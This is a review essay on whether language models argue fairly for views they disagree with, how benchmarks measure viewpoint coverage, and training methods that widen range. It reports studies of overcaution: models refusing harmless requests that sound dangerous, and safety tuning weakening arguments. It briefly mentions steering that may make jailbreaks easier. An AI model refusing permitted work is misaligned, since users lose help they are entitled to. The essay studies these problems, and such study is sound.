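This is the best evidence that current models will argue wholeheartedly against the side they would pick, but it is weaker evidence that they argue well. The judges scored how firmly a reply took a side, so a rant about selfish parents would score highly. Nearly every reply was also at the top of the scale, so the test couldn't have detected a modest difference in quality between a model's two essays.

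Some models had few strong positions to set aside when arguing for other views. When forced to choose, Claude Sonnet 5 took a strong position on only 4% of the policy questions, while Muse Glimmer, one of the three open models in the study, did so on 73%.

The results look less encouraging beside the 2026 audit by Phan and colleagues, in which leading models often did not fully help with one-sided requests. The audit used different models and different wording. "Tell me how bad capitalism is" could be a request for a speech or a sincere question from someone who wants a fair answer. "Give the strongest good-faith argument" is clearly a request for one side's case, so users who want a steelman should probably use that wording.

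#### What happens when the user asks for help instead

The same models behaved very differently when the user wanted help with a decision. On policy questions, three of them mostly agreed with the user, Grok 4.6 promoted its own view, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer gave no verdict in about 88% of replies.

In the hypothetical condition, models criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when they would have picked the other side, and 16% of the time when they would have picked the user's side. In 85% of replies that argued against the user, the models didn't mention having a view of their own.

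All six models promoted their own side more than four times as strongly on moral questions as on policy questions, which could matter for philosophical positions. A student who asks for the best antinatalist argument may well get it. But a student who says "I'm starting to think having children is wrong" and asks for help thinking it over may get the case against antinatalism, without seeing the argument the model could have written for it.

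Pradhan and colleagues also used a linear probe on the three open models. It could recover a model's own side in every condition, even when the text did not reveal it. Pushing the hidden states away from that side reversed Qwen's hypothetical replies, from an average of +1.29 to −1.76, but the models still argued the requested side in the advocacy condition. The position therefore seems to be present throughout but to affect the text only in some kinds of conversation. Qwen fits this account less well than the others because its $m$ for advocacy rose from 0.03 to 0.50 under the same push.

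### Persuading a judge

A debate might separate good arguments from merely firm ones if stance scores can't. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested four models that are now old: o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked each model 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, five times and then again in different words. They discarded every question on which any model changed its answer after rewording, which left 145.

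In the main debates, two models each wrote about 200 words per round for three rounds, without seeing the other's argument for that round. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, chose the winner. Each model argued both sides, and Carro and colleagues repeated the judging with the arguments in the opposite order. (Order matters a lot. When one debater could reply to the other within a round, the judge favoured whoever spoke second.)

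All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the side they favoured. They also won more often on that side when they had no opponent and only answered the judge's questions.

The judge's own leanings may partly explain why models appear to make a weaker case for views they reject. In the main debates, the judge, Haiku, chose the same answer to a question in 84.5% of its verdicts on average, regardless of which model argued for it. If Haiku tends to favour the same answers as the debaters, which is likely for models trained on similar text, then a model arguing against the answer it favours is usually also arguing against the one Haiku favours.

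Some positions are also harder to defend. Some of the dilemmas had one plainly better action, and discarding unstable answers probably increased their share. A model that loses while defending the worse action hasn't necessarily argued badly. A fairer test would use questions on which the models disagree, and compare arguments for the same position from a model that favours it and one that doesn't.

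Carro and colleagues tried to measure the quality of arguments separately from whether they won. They gave GPT-5 pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's own side and one against it, without revealing which was which. For all four models, GPT-5 rated the arguments against the model's own side as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to contain more evidence and examples.

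Carro and colleagues call this a paradox and suggest that defending a position one rejects may take more elaborate work, as lying does for people, though they doubt how far the comparison holds. The paradox mostly disappears if the judge's opinions decided the debates. The quality ratings are hard to explain this way, because if GPT-5 mostly agreed with the debaters, any bias from its own opinions should have gone the other way. These ratings therefore count against the idea that models write worse for a side they wouldn't pick. However, they come from one AI judge, and clarity is only part of a good steelman, as the perfectly clear overcrowding argument shows.

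### Do safety measures weaken arguments?

None of the experiments above varies safety tuning, which is separate from the side a model favours. The closest experiment that does vary it is from 2024 and used a small, now outdated model.

In *Is Safer Better?*, Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues (2024) had a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model write replies to posts from a white supremacist forum. They included a safety instruction in the prompt for half of the replies. Seventeen volunteers rated a sample of the replies from 1 to 5.

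The replies written without the instruction scored higher for cogency (3.38 to 3.04), which covers the number of supporting arguments and their logic. The gap was largest, at 3.53 to 2.78, when the prompt didn't name a particular claim to attack. The volunteers found both sets about equally polite and suitable. With the instruction, the model more often denounced the post and called for a fairer society, and less often explained why the post was wrong.

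This suggests that caution can weaken even an argument that safety teams would approve of. A weak case for anarchism therefore doesn't prove that a developer dislikes anarchism.

The evidence is thin, however. The main difference had a p-value of 0.017, which would narrowly miss significance after a strict correction for the four qualities that the volunteers rated. Each reply was also limited to two sentences, which left little room for an argument. Most importantly, the safety measure was an instruction, not training. The instruction was to promote "fairness and positivity", so the uplifting phrases may simply show that the model followed it.

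Anthropic could run a much better experiment because it keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models, with reduced harmlessness training, to measure what the models could do if misused. In simulated influence campaigns, the helpful-only Claude Sonnet 5 achieved 50.8% of the goals in a voter-suppression scenario and 43.3% in one about stirring up social divisions. Anthropic reports that fully trained versions refuse such tasks essentially from the start.

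Those refusals are reasonable and are not evidence about honest argument. But the same two models could each write the strongest case for fifty views, and readers could compare the results without knowing which model wrote each one. Outsiders might be able to run this comparison, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 mentions external evaluators who test models with harmlessness training, without it, or both.

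### Radical positions

Most of this evidence concerns familiar disagreements. Anthropic's topics come from current American politics, and OpenAI took many of its topics from American party platforms. Pradhan and colleagues add etiquette, software and moral dilemmas, and Carro and colleagues add disputes such as whether advanced AI threatens humanity. None of these tests was designed to cover antinatalism, anarchism or moral nihilism (the view that nothing is right or wrong). A model that argues both sides of student debt forcefully has plenty of examples of both to draw on, but it might do much worse with a view that appears in its training data mostly in critics' summaries.

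Paired requests also work poorly for radical positions, because many have no natural opposite. The opposite of antinatalism could be the ordinary belief that people may have children or the unusual belief that they must. Persuasion is hard to test because nearly every judge starts out opposed. Even an excellent case will usually fail to convince them, so researchers would have to measure how far each judge's opinion moved.

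Researchers could run an ideological Turing test by collecting short essays by antinatalists, having models write others of the same length, and asking a separate group of antinatalists which are genuine. A model passes if the readers do no better than chance. With 200 independent guesses, readers guessing at random would get between about 43% and 57% right in 95% of trials. The readers should also say which essays they would be happy to see published in defence of their view, because a mediocre essay could still pass as the work of an average antinatalist.

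Readers might identify the model by its prose style rather than its reasoning. One possible remedy is to have the model imitate human writing, as Nie and colleagues did when building their benchmark for counting opinions. They had GPT-4o expand one-line opinions into paragraphs in the style of real Reddit comments. Human raters checked 100 of the paragraphs and gave them 4.92 out of 5 for fidelity to the original opinion and 4.42 for natural writing. However, the raters did not necessarily hold those opinions, and GPT-4o started from a stated opinion and a related comment, which is much easier than working out what an antinatalist would say.

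Testing several radical views would also help to show whether a model fails because it lacks knowledge or because it is cautious. Developers have good reason to train models to be very careful about suicide, and someone who writes that it is better never to have been born may be at risk. A model that has learned to respond to despair with reassurance could easily add reassurance to a philosophical argument for antinatalism. Moral nihilism has a weaker link to such risks. If a model passed with nihilism but failed with antinatalism, and its helpful-only version passed with both, safety tuning would be the likely cause of the failure.

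## How much of human opinion a default answer covers

Most people who ask a chatbot about a contested subject ask a general question, such as whether the government should tighten gun laws, or request an essay on a topic like nuclear power. They don't ask for the case for one side. A model's ability to argue for antinatalism makes no difference to someone who never thinks to ask for that argument. So the default answer probably has more influence on which views people see than anything a model will write on request.

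### Coverage and validity

To judge a default answer, researchers need a list of the views that people hold, called a *reference set*. *Coverage* is the share of the reference set that the answer includes. *Validity* is the share of the answer's views that appear in the reference set.

Suppose people hold five views on private property: leave it alone, tax it more heavily, nationalise the largest firms, hand firms to their workers, or abolish it. A model's answer presents the first three and a return to feudal land tenure, which nobody supports. Its coverage is 60%, because it includes three of the five views people hold, and its validity is 75%, because people hold three of the four views it presents.

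Neither number means much alone. A model could raise its coverage by listing every position it can generate, and an answer that presented only the most popular view would have a validity of 100%. Wu and Bodhwani therefore want studies of Overton pluralism to check that people hold the views in an answer. They found 29 papers, up to October 2026, that tested a defined kind of pluralism against human data, and only four of them concerned Overton pluralism.

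### Asking people whether an answer represents them

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) had 1,208 Americans judge whether models' answers covered their own views. The participants mirrored the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. The 60 questions in the benchmark, OvertonBench, include 15 on political subjects such as healthcare and free speech, and 45 from PRISM on subjects such as work, religion and family.

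Each participant took three questions. For each one, they wrote down their own opinion, read answers from eight models, and rated from 1 to 5 how fully each answer represented their perspective. They also voted on at least ten opinions that other participants had written.

An algorithm builds the reference set by grouping people who voted similarly on the statements, and each group counts as one view. A model covers a view if the group rates the model's answer 4 ("mostly represented") or higher on average. The model's score is its average coverage over all the questions, and a second score weights each view by the number of people who hold it.

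On gun control, for instance, the algorithm found six views. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws to reduce violence, and about 5% wanted some regulation but also affirmed the right to bear arms. An answer that satisfied only these two groups would have a score of 2/6, or 0.33, and a weighted score of 0.66.

The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. A model that covered exactly one view per question would have scored 0.169, which implies that a typical question had about six views and that each model covered two or three of them. When a view counted as covered if any of the eight answers satisfied its holders, the score rose to only 0.687.

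The models didn't just satisfy the largest group on each question either. A model that did so, and satisfied nobody else, would have earned a weighted score of 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings in large groups are noisier because people who share a view may disagree about whether an answer represents it. For example, someone who wants stricter gun laws because of school shootings may not feel that a paragraph about background checks represents her view.

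An answer may mention a view only briefly and grudgingly, and people who hold that view may reasonably rate the answer a 2. A score of 0.39 therefore doesn't mean that answers leave out 61% of views. Because it uses these ratings, OvertonBench is a stricter test than counting mentions, and a better one for radical views, which are more likely to get this treatment. It doesn't measure validity, so it doesn't penalize answers for including views that nobody holds.

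### Why a neutral answer can leave people out

Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with an earlier study in which people judged how far models' answers slanted towards Democrats or Republicans. Across the seven models and 15 questions that both studies used, answers that people judged more neutral tended to have lower coverage (correlation −0.41).

An answer can look neutral without covering many views. "Gun policy means balancing public safety against constitutional rights, and thoughtful people disagree" leans neither way, but it includes none of the six groups' own reasons. An answer that gave the Democratic and Republican cases equal space would also look neutral but could miss four of the groups. But an answer that explained five views in detail might strike readers as slanted if three of them were left of centre.

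The explanation is more convincing than the correlation, which is based on only seven models. With so few, a correlation at least that large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini may account for much of the pattern, because it had the highest coverage on these questions and was the second most slanted model in the earlier study.

Meta's models provide weak evidence for the same conclusion. Meta said that Llama 4 showed a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3, and Llama 4 also refuses fewer political prompts. But Llama 3.3 had slightly higher coverage on both the political and PRISM questions. A developer can apparently make a model more even-handed and more willing to answer political prompts without making its default answers represent more people.

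### Can a model stand in for the participants?

Surveys like this are slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the participants' ratings on the political questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the human and automated scores, which seems high enough for the automated scores to replace the survey in everyday use.

That number overstates the judge's accuracy. It was calculated by replacing the human ratings for one model at a time and keeping those for the other seven, so most of each ranking was bound to match. The rank correlation between the eight predicted scores and the eight human scores is only about 0.26. The largest error was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the second-lowest human score (0.226) and the highest predicted score (0.329).

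Developers can't easily run a survey after every training run. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which trains models for coverage, instead uses a judge model to predict the ratings.

### Six models and 107 Swedish issues

A more reassuring news report from Chalmers University of Technology, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (October 2026), said that only Grok stood out from the middle of Swedish politics. But the study behind it shows that most of the models did not reach the middle by writing balanced texts.

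In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) combined 107 policy proposals, such as adopting the euro, with 77 writing tasks, such as policy briefs, speeches and social media captions. They worded each request in a neutral, a positive and a negative form and sent every version, in Swedish, to six models, for a total of 148,302 requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each text on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con" and marked refusals separately. Refusals made up 0.9% of the responses.

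The table covers the neutral requests. It counts the proposals on which at least half of a model's texts had the same label.

| Model | Usually balanced | Usually in favour | Usually against | No usual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 77 | 7 | 0 | 23 |
| Gemini | 43 | 27 | 0 | 37 |
| Claude | 31 | 21 | 0 | 55 |
| Mistral | 22 | 31 | 0 | 54 |
| DeepSeek | 11 | 38 | 0 | 58 |
| Grok | 9 | 50 | 0 | 48 |

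Only GPT was balanced on most proposals. DeepSeek is one of the five models in the middle, although the proposals on which it usually wrote one-sided texts outnumber those it treated evenly by more than three to one.

The zeros in the "against" column suggest why. Bruinsma and colleagues' examples of neutral requests include one, in translation, for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. Most people would take that as a request for the case in favour. If many of the neutral requests read this way, the models were largely following instructions.

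The results on two proposals about gender support this. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour), the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although few people want both. A writer who supports whatever the request proposes will side with the left on some proposals and the right on others, and end up in the middle on average.

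The measure of each model's distance from the parties has a similar problem. Bruinsma and colleagues scored each party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2, never 0. A perfectly balanced model would therefore be at least one point from every party on every proposal, and its closest party would be the one with the mildest positions. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, but the differences between parties weren't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Bruinsma and colleagues don't claim that any model favours a party.

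The finding about Grok is more reliable because it compares models on identical requests. Grok scored −0.46 on the third legal gender and +1.92 on repealing the Act, so it was more conservative than the others on two proposals that point in opposite political directions. On requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, it scored +1.22, while the others averaged −0.03. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects this with Elon Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views. Grok adds some variety to the market. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had such similar profiles that someone who consulted all four would learn little more about how opinions differ than someone who consulted one.

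The texts could have looked more one-sided than they were for two reasons. The researchers capped answers at 1,024 tokens and kept those that hit the limit, so an essay might have been cut off before it reached the objections. They also had not yet finished checking the automatic labels against human ones.

Another 2026 test found almost the opposite about GPT. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, the Washington Post found that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. The two tests used different questions and languages, and possibly different versions of GPT, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other. But they make it hard to describe how balanced a model's default answers are without specifying what the user asked. Gemini's 93%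 also measures only how often it presented two sides, while OvertonBench typically found about six.

### The variety of claims, compared with a web search

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured the diversity of the claims models make about a topic, whichever side those claims support. They gave 27 systems 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, including democracy, nuclear weapons, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. A language model split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, and a classifier grouped claims that imply each other. The diversity score uses the Vendi score's formula, with each group's share of the claims in place of an eigenvalue. A hundred equally common claims give a score of 100. Two claims that split 90 to 10 give only 1.4, because the rare one adds little. Larger samples contain more rare claims, so Wright and colleagues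 trimmed the samples to make them equally complete before comparing them.

The scores rose over three years in every model family except Alibaba's Qwen, with the largest jumps for Gemma 3 and GPT-5. This is good evidence against the idea that chatbots' answers keep getting narrower. But even the best system, GPT-5, scored only 2,621, while the top 40 Google results for the same topic scored 3,110.

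GPT-5, the best chatbot, was about 16% less diverse than web search. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026) reported that it trails by nearly 19%, but that figure is how much more diverse the web pages were than GPT-5 (18.7%). The true gap is probably larger, because the sample of web pages was too incomplete to trim fairly. It is certainly larger for most models. The average system working from memory scored about 940 for diversity, less than a third of the web's score, and giving systems search results added about 657.

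Smaller models produced more varied claims than larger ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise more and so repeat themselves. Or smaller models may make more mistakes, since each new mistake counts as a new claim. The score does not check validity, and Wright and colleagues acknowledge that diversity needs to be read alongside factual accuracy. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared reviews by models with reviews by people. There, too, a smaller model, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, generally covered more topics than GPT-4.1, and the paper describes the models' coverage as more spurious than systematic.

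A set of claims can also be varied without containing varied opinions. An essay on the Berlin Wall could add twenty facts about its construction and still give only one view of why it fell. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* makes the related point that a system that always answers correctly can still narrow people's access to knowledge if it keeps using one framing where several are valid.

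Dissenting accounts from outside the English-speaking world may be especially easy to miss. Wright and colleagues checked eight countries, and for five of them the models' claims matched the English Wikipedia significantly more than the Wikipedia in the local language. The reverse was true for none of the eight.

### Missing from the edges

Models may miss views at random, or they may mostly miss the unusual ones. Yang, Wenger and So (2026) offer a way to find out in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, though they applied it to creative tasks rather than politics. People and models listed unusual uses for objects, listed unrelated words, and wrote Harry Potter fan fiction.

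The method converts each text to an embedding and counts two texts as a match if their embeddings are close enough. In one illustration, people suggest using a rope to lasso cattle, to lasso cows and steer, to make a swing, and as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using the rope as a lash. The model's lasso idea matches the first two human ideas and its swing idea matches the third, so coverage is 3/4. Two of the model's three ideas have a human match, so validity (Yang and colleagues call it the *in-boundary rate*) is 2/3.

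They then compared five open models with a second group of people, using equal numbers of responses:

| Task | Coverage, models | Coverage, people | Validity, models | Validity, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for objects | 35% | 89% | 94% | 90% |
| Unrelated words | 39% | 89% | 98% | 93% |
| Fan fiction | 47% | 89% | 97% | 90% |

The models produced fewer unusual responses than people did, and covered about half as much of the range of human responses, or less. The gap was largest for responses that had few others close to them. In the fan fiction, the human passages that the models missed were more likely than the ones they covered to have fragmentary prose or characters from outside Harry Potter's world.

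A radical essay could sit near the centre rather than at the edges if it used familiar vocabulary, because even essays for and against abolishing property can have very similar embeddings. The exact percentages also depend on how close two answers must be to count as a match. For uses of objects, the models' coverage ranged from 21% to 60% of the human figure as Yang and colleagues moved the cut-off.

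Raising the sampling temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 also increased the models' average coverage of object uses from 21% to 50%, while validity fell only from 97% to 92%. So the models could produce much of the range that they rarely showed at the lower temperature. That is encouraging for anyone who controls the temperature, but people who use a finished chatbot usually don't.

### When the user reveals a belief

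The prompts in these tests leave out the user's opinion, but real users often reveal theirs. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* describes PluralEval, a method that breaks real discussions into separate claims and checks how many a model's answer covers. Coverage fell when the prompt revealed what the user believed, and the paper attributes this drop to sycophancy.

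Someone who writes "I've come to think property is theft, what do you make of it?" may therefore read about fewer views than someone who asks the question without stating an opinion. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may narrow its answer even when the user states no opinion in the question. Bruinsma and colleagues tested single requests without any history, and they plan to study longer conversations next.

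### What the reference set leaves out

Coverage is only as good as the list of views behind it, and the ways of making that list tend to drop rare views.

OvertonBench had about 60 participants per question. If 4% of the public would abolish private property, more than half of random samples of 60 would include fewer than three abolitionists. A view that 1% hold would be missing from more than half of such samples. The abolitionists who do take part may be too few to form a group, and the algorithm will then put them with the people whose votes most resemble theirs, probably socialists. If the socialists feel that an answer represents them, the benchmark counts the abolitionists' view as covered.

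Clustering does sometimes keep small groups separate. On a question about carbon emissions, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found groups of 49, 8 and 3 people. But an average of three ratings can fall above or below 4 by chance, and Wu and Bodhwani warn that clustering can produce brittle categories.

Suppose the abolitionists drop out of the five views on property. The following table shows what happens to two answers, each of which presents the three most familiar views and one more:

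| Fourth view in the answer | All five views listed: coverage, validity | Abolition left off: coverage, validity |
|---|---|---|
| Feudal land tenure | 60%, 75% | 75%, 75% |
| Abolition | 80%, 100% | 75%, 75% |

The answer that mentions abolition scores clearly better with the full list, but the two answers score the same with the shorter list, where abolition looks as baseless as feudalism. Leaving a rare view off the list therefore removes the penalty for omitting it and lowers the scores of answers that include it. Training a model to score well on the shorter list would not reward it for mentioning abolition and would somewhat discourage it from doing so.

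Screening views for reasonableness, which the theory of Overton pluralism requires, has the same effect. The unweighted OvertonBench score gives small groups that make the list as much weight as large ones. The weighted score deliberately gives them less, so that omitting a very rare view lowers a model's score only slightly.

Other studies limit the range of views when they choose their questions. Bruinsma and colleagues took 97 of their 107 proposals from Swedish voter guides. These guides exist to show how the parliamentary parties differ, and a proposal that every party rejects does little to help with that. Wright and colleagues chose only topics with a reasonably developed Wikipedia article, and acknowledge that this excluded niche ones. A model could do very well on all of these tests without ever mentioning a view such as anarchism.

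Researchers could fix this through targeted recruiting. For the property question, they could add thirty abolitionists to the sample, keep them as a separate group even if the algorithm would group them with others based on their votes, and report their ratings separately. They could do the same for monarchists or antinatalists. The benchmark would then show when an answer leaves out these groups' views, though it wouldn't settle whether the answer should include them.

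### Can these gaps be blamed on tuning?

The studies of coverage described here tested models after tuning, and without a base model for comparison they can't show that tuning caused the gaps. UC Riverside (2026) shows how easily tuning can be blamed anyway. Its account of research on ChatGPT and Gemini reports that the two models' answers closely resembled each other even where they departed from the wider range on the web, and it mentions guardrails that steer answers away from controversial or emotional language. Those guardrails are a plausible cause, but the comparison didn't test them, and similar training text or a shared tendency to write tidy summaries could have the same result.

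For a single answer, tuning may well have increased coverage, since the base-model answers that Lake and colleagues collected mostly took one side. If each of those satisfied one group, a base model would score around 0.17 on OvertonBench, less than half of what the tuned models achieved. (Poole-Dayan and colleagues object that Lake's yes-or-no questions are too simple for a benchmark, which is fair, so this is a guess about what their own test would find.)

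The comparison could easily reverse over many answers, because the views in a base model's answers vary more. Researchers could settle this with OvertonBench by scoring one answer and then a pool of twenty from each model, and by including a version trained without safety data.

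## Training methods meant to keep range without adding harm

A narrow range of views is an unavoidable result of safety tuning only if developers can't widen it without letting more harmful output through. Some researchers try to widen it by making a model's answers more varied, and others by stopping the model from refusing harmless requests.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' method, *verbalized sampling*, needs no training, so it is useful for checking whether a tuned model still has the range it seems to have lost. The user asks for five stories about a bear, each with a probability, instead of just one story. In a stronger version, the user asks only for answers with a probability below 10%.

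Zhang and colleagues reason that a tuned model gives the most typical response to whatever the user requests. A user who requests a joke gets the most typical joke, while one who requests several jokes with probabilities gets a typical spread of jokes, which should look more like what the base model learned. When the researchers asked models directly for US states, the models kept naming the same few, such as California and Texas. With verbalized sampling, Claude Sonnet 4's probabilities, averaged over ten attempts, closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of training text.

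In creative writing, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did, and it recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Diversity increased more in more capable models. Much of the variety had therefore survived tuning, at least for stories, poems and jokes. The missing third could be a real loss, or it could be incoherent text that makes base models look varied.

Asking for probabilities may not matter much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions with many answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, its coverage was 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% with probabilities added. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. In creative writing, however, Zhang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling had an advantage over plain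 lists. Someone who wants to see more views on private property can probably get them by asking for ten positions instead of one, with or without probabilities.

Neither test covered political opinions. Zhang and colleagues report no loss of factual accuracy or safety, but they checked accuracy with commonsense questions, which are very different from a request for the least likely opinions about immigration.

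### Training for variety

Soft Preference Learning, the method from Slocum and colleagues, trains the model itself to give varied output by giving entropy its own coefficient $\alpha$. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data with $\beta=0.1$, and raised $\alpha$ in steps from 0.1, which is equivalent to ordinary DPO, to 1.1.

The usual way to get more varied answers is to raise the sampling temperature, but this adds randomness to each word and soon produces gibberish. Soft Preference Learning instead flattens the probabilities of whole answers. Slocum and colleagues compared the two approaches by pairing each of three diversity measures with each of three quality measures. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than a higher temperature on all nine pairs, and beat more careful sampling methods on six.

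Each model also wrote 32 open-ended answers to each of 60 Political Compass statements, and GPT-4o mini rated the stance of every answer from strong disagreement to strong agreement. At $\alpha=0.2$, a model's answers to the same statement varied more in stance than under DPO. They varied about as much as DPO's answers at a temperature of 1.4, but were far more coherent.

This is direct evidence that a change in training can widen the range of stances a model takes unprompted. The measure is crude, though. GPT-4o mini rated one answer as "strongly agree" even though half of it was gibberish, so some of the spread at high temperature is noise. The published example from Soft Preference Learning is readable, but it supports its claim about social class with a quotation from Frantz Fanon, given with a page number, that barely makes sense and is probably invented.

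Greater variety can also reduce accuracy when only one answer counts. In a separate experiment on school maths, a model trained with $\alpha=0.11$ solved 24.3% of easy problems on the first attempt, compared with 34.2% for DPO. On hard problems with 128 attempts, it found a correct answer 58.3% of the time, compared with 48.8% for DPO. The added variety is therefore useful to people who can check many answers, but most chatbot users read only one and would get worse results. This loss may not carry over to political questions, where an unusual answer isn't necessarily worse.

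Slocum and colleagues got the best results with $\alpha$ well below 1, the value that would preserve raters' proportions. At $\alpha=0.2$, with an evenly split reference model, a 60/40 split among raters would become about 88/12 in the model's outputs, which is far from proportional but much better than the 98/2 of ordinary training.

### Training for coverage

A model can also learn to put more views into a single answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* does this with a list of at least five perspectives for each training question, mostly written by a language model and reviewed by people. The model being trained writes its own list, then a summary for the reader. A program pairs perspectives from the two lists, using each only once, to calculate the answer's coverage. It also calculates uniqueness, the share of the answer's perspectives that are distinct.

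Suppose the reference list for the property question has five views. An answer gives five perspectives, of which three match the list and the other two repeat each other. Its coverage is 60% and its uniqueness is 80%. The reward is up to 1.5 points for coverage and up to 0.3 for uniqueness, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely.

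The uniqueness term keeps the model from padding its answers to match more of the list. Without it, answers kept getting longer.

Training raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3's average score for expressing the listed perspectives from 21.0 to 47.2. Asking the untrained model for several perspectives raised it to only 27.3, and GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 when also asked for several. However, the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions, which favours the trained model.

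An adapted version of OvertonBench is a fairer test because its questions come from a different source. On its political questions, the trained Qwen3 scored 0.363, compared with 0.265 for the same model with a prompt asking for several views. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 barely improved, from 0.258 to 0.273. GPT-5.4 scored 0.376 with only the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted these scores in place of human participants, so small differences mean little.

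The answers with a wider range of views were not obviously worse. GPT-5.4 rated them on qualities including factuality and clarity, and the trained Qwen3 averaged 4.73, compared with 4.37 for the prompted version. The main experiments did not test for harmful output. The researchers acknowledge that their data may favour the values of majority groups, and an answer gets no coverage credit for a view missing from the reference list.

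In *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2025) looked for a method that needed much less data. For each perspective, they ran the model on 50 examples, each with and without a comment written from that perspective. They averaged the differences in the model's sparse autoencoder features, then added this average back while the model answered new questions. They also tried *pluralistic decoding*, which runs the model once per perspective and combines the next-word predictions, giving extra weight to words that the comments made more likely.

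They compared the models' answers to international survey questions with people's answers, using a distance that is zero for a perfect match. Steering reduced the distance from 0.345 to 0.291 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.414 to 0.289 for Gemma 2 9B. Pluralistic decoding with a comment for every question did better, at 0.245 for Llama and 0.239 for Gemma. But for Gemma, just putting three examples in the prompt gave a distance of 0.290, almost the same as steering.

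These were base models, so the experiment doesn't show that steering can restore what tuning removed. Luo and colleagues say that steering doesn't combine well with alignment tuning, produces more nonsense, and might make models easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety training). Their tests on hate speech and misinformation measured whether the models could recognise such content, not whether they would write it. Steering doubled Llama's score for detecting hate speech but cut Gemma's by about two fifths.

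### Refusing fewer harmless requests

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested whether the wording of safety examples causes false refusals. A typical example opens with a stock phrase such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that" and then gives a reason. Kim and Kim trained four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, changing only which parts of the refusals they kept. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The harmless requests in it sound dangerous, such as asking where to shoot a good photo.

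| What the training refusals contained | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests answered, two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase and reason | 39% | 2%, 2% |
| Stock phrase only | 48% | 3%, 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2%, 6% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 80% | 4%, 5% |

Dropping the stock phrase nearly doubled the share of harmless requests that the model answered, but on one test it also slightly increased how often the model complied with harmful requests. On four sets of jailbreak-style requests, the model gave harmful help 20% of the time without the phrase and 21% with it.

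Kim and Kim suggest that the model associates the stock phrase with individual words. When they kept the phrase only in examples containing "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless requests containing that word. The figure was 88% to 90% when they kept the phrase only in examples containing some other word. A model could plausibly learn to react similarly to "abolish" or "revolution", though they tested no political words. Another result complicates this explanation, because opening every reason with "Thank you for asking!" reduced the share of harmless requests answered from 71% to 44%. A fixed opening therefore seems to make the model answer fewer harmless requests even when it doesn't express a refusal.

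A model trained to explain its objections instead of refusing can still fail to give users what they asked for. If it mistook a request for an essay in favor of abolishing property for something harmful, it would probably write a paragraph about the dangers of abolishing property instead.

OpenAI's *safe completions* change what the training rewards. Earlier models learned to comply or refuse according to the apparent intent of the request. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, instead judge the answer. They first train the model on examples in which it consults the safety policy and then answers fully, answers in general terms, or declines and offers an alternative. In reinforcement learning, one grader then scores how helpful each answer is and another scores how well it follows the policy, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

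$$r=h\times s.$$

Suppose a user asks for a sermon in favour of theocracy. With invented scores, a sermon that dwells on punishing unbelievers might get 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, for a reward of 0.36. A sermon without that passage might get 0.8 and 1, for a reward of 0.8, and a bare refusal might get 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. These rewards encourage the model to make the case for theocracy without the abuse, which serves both range and safety.

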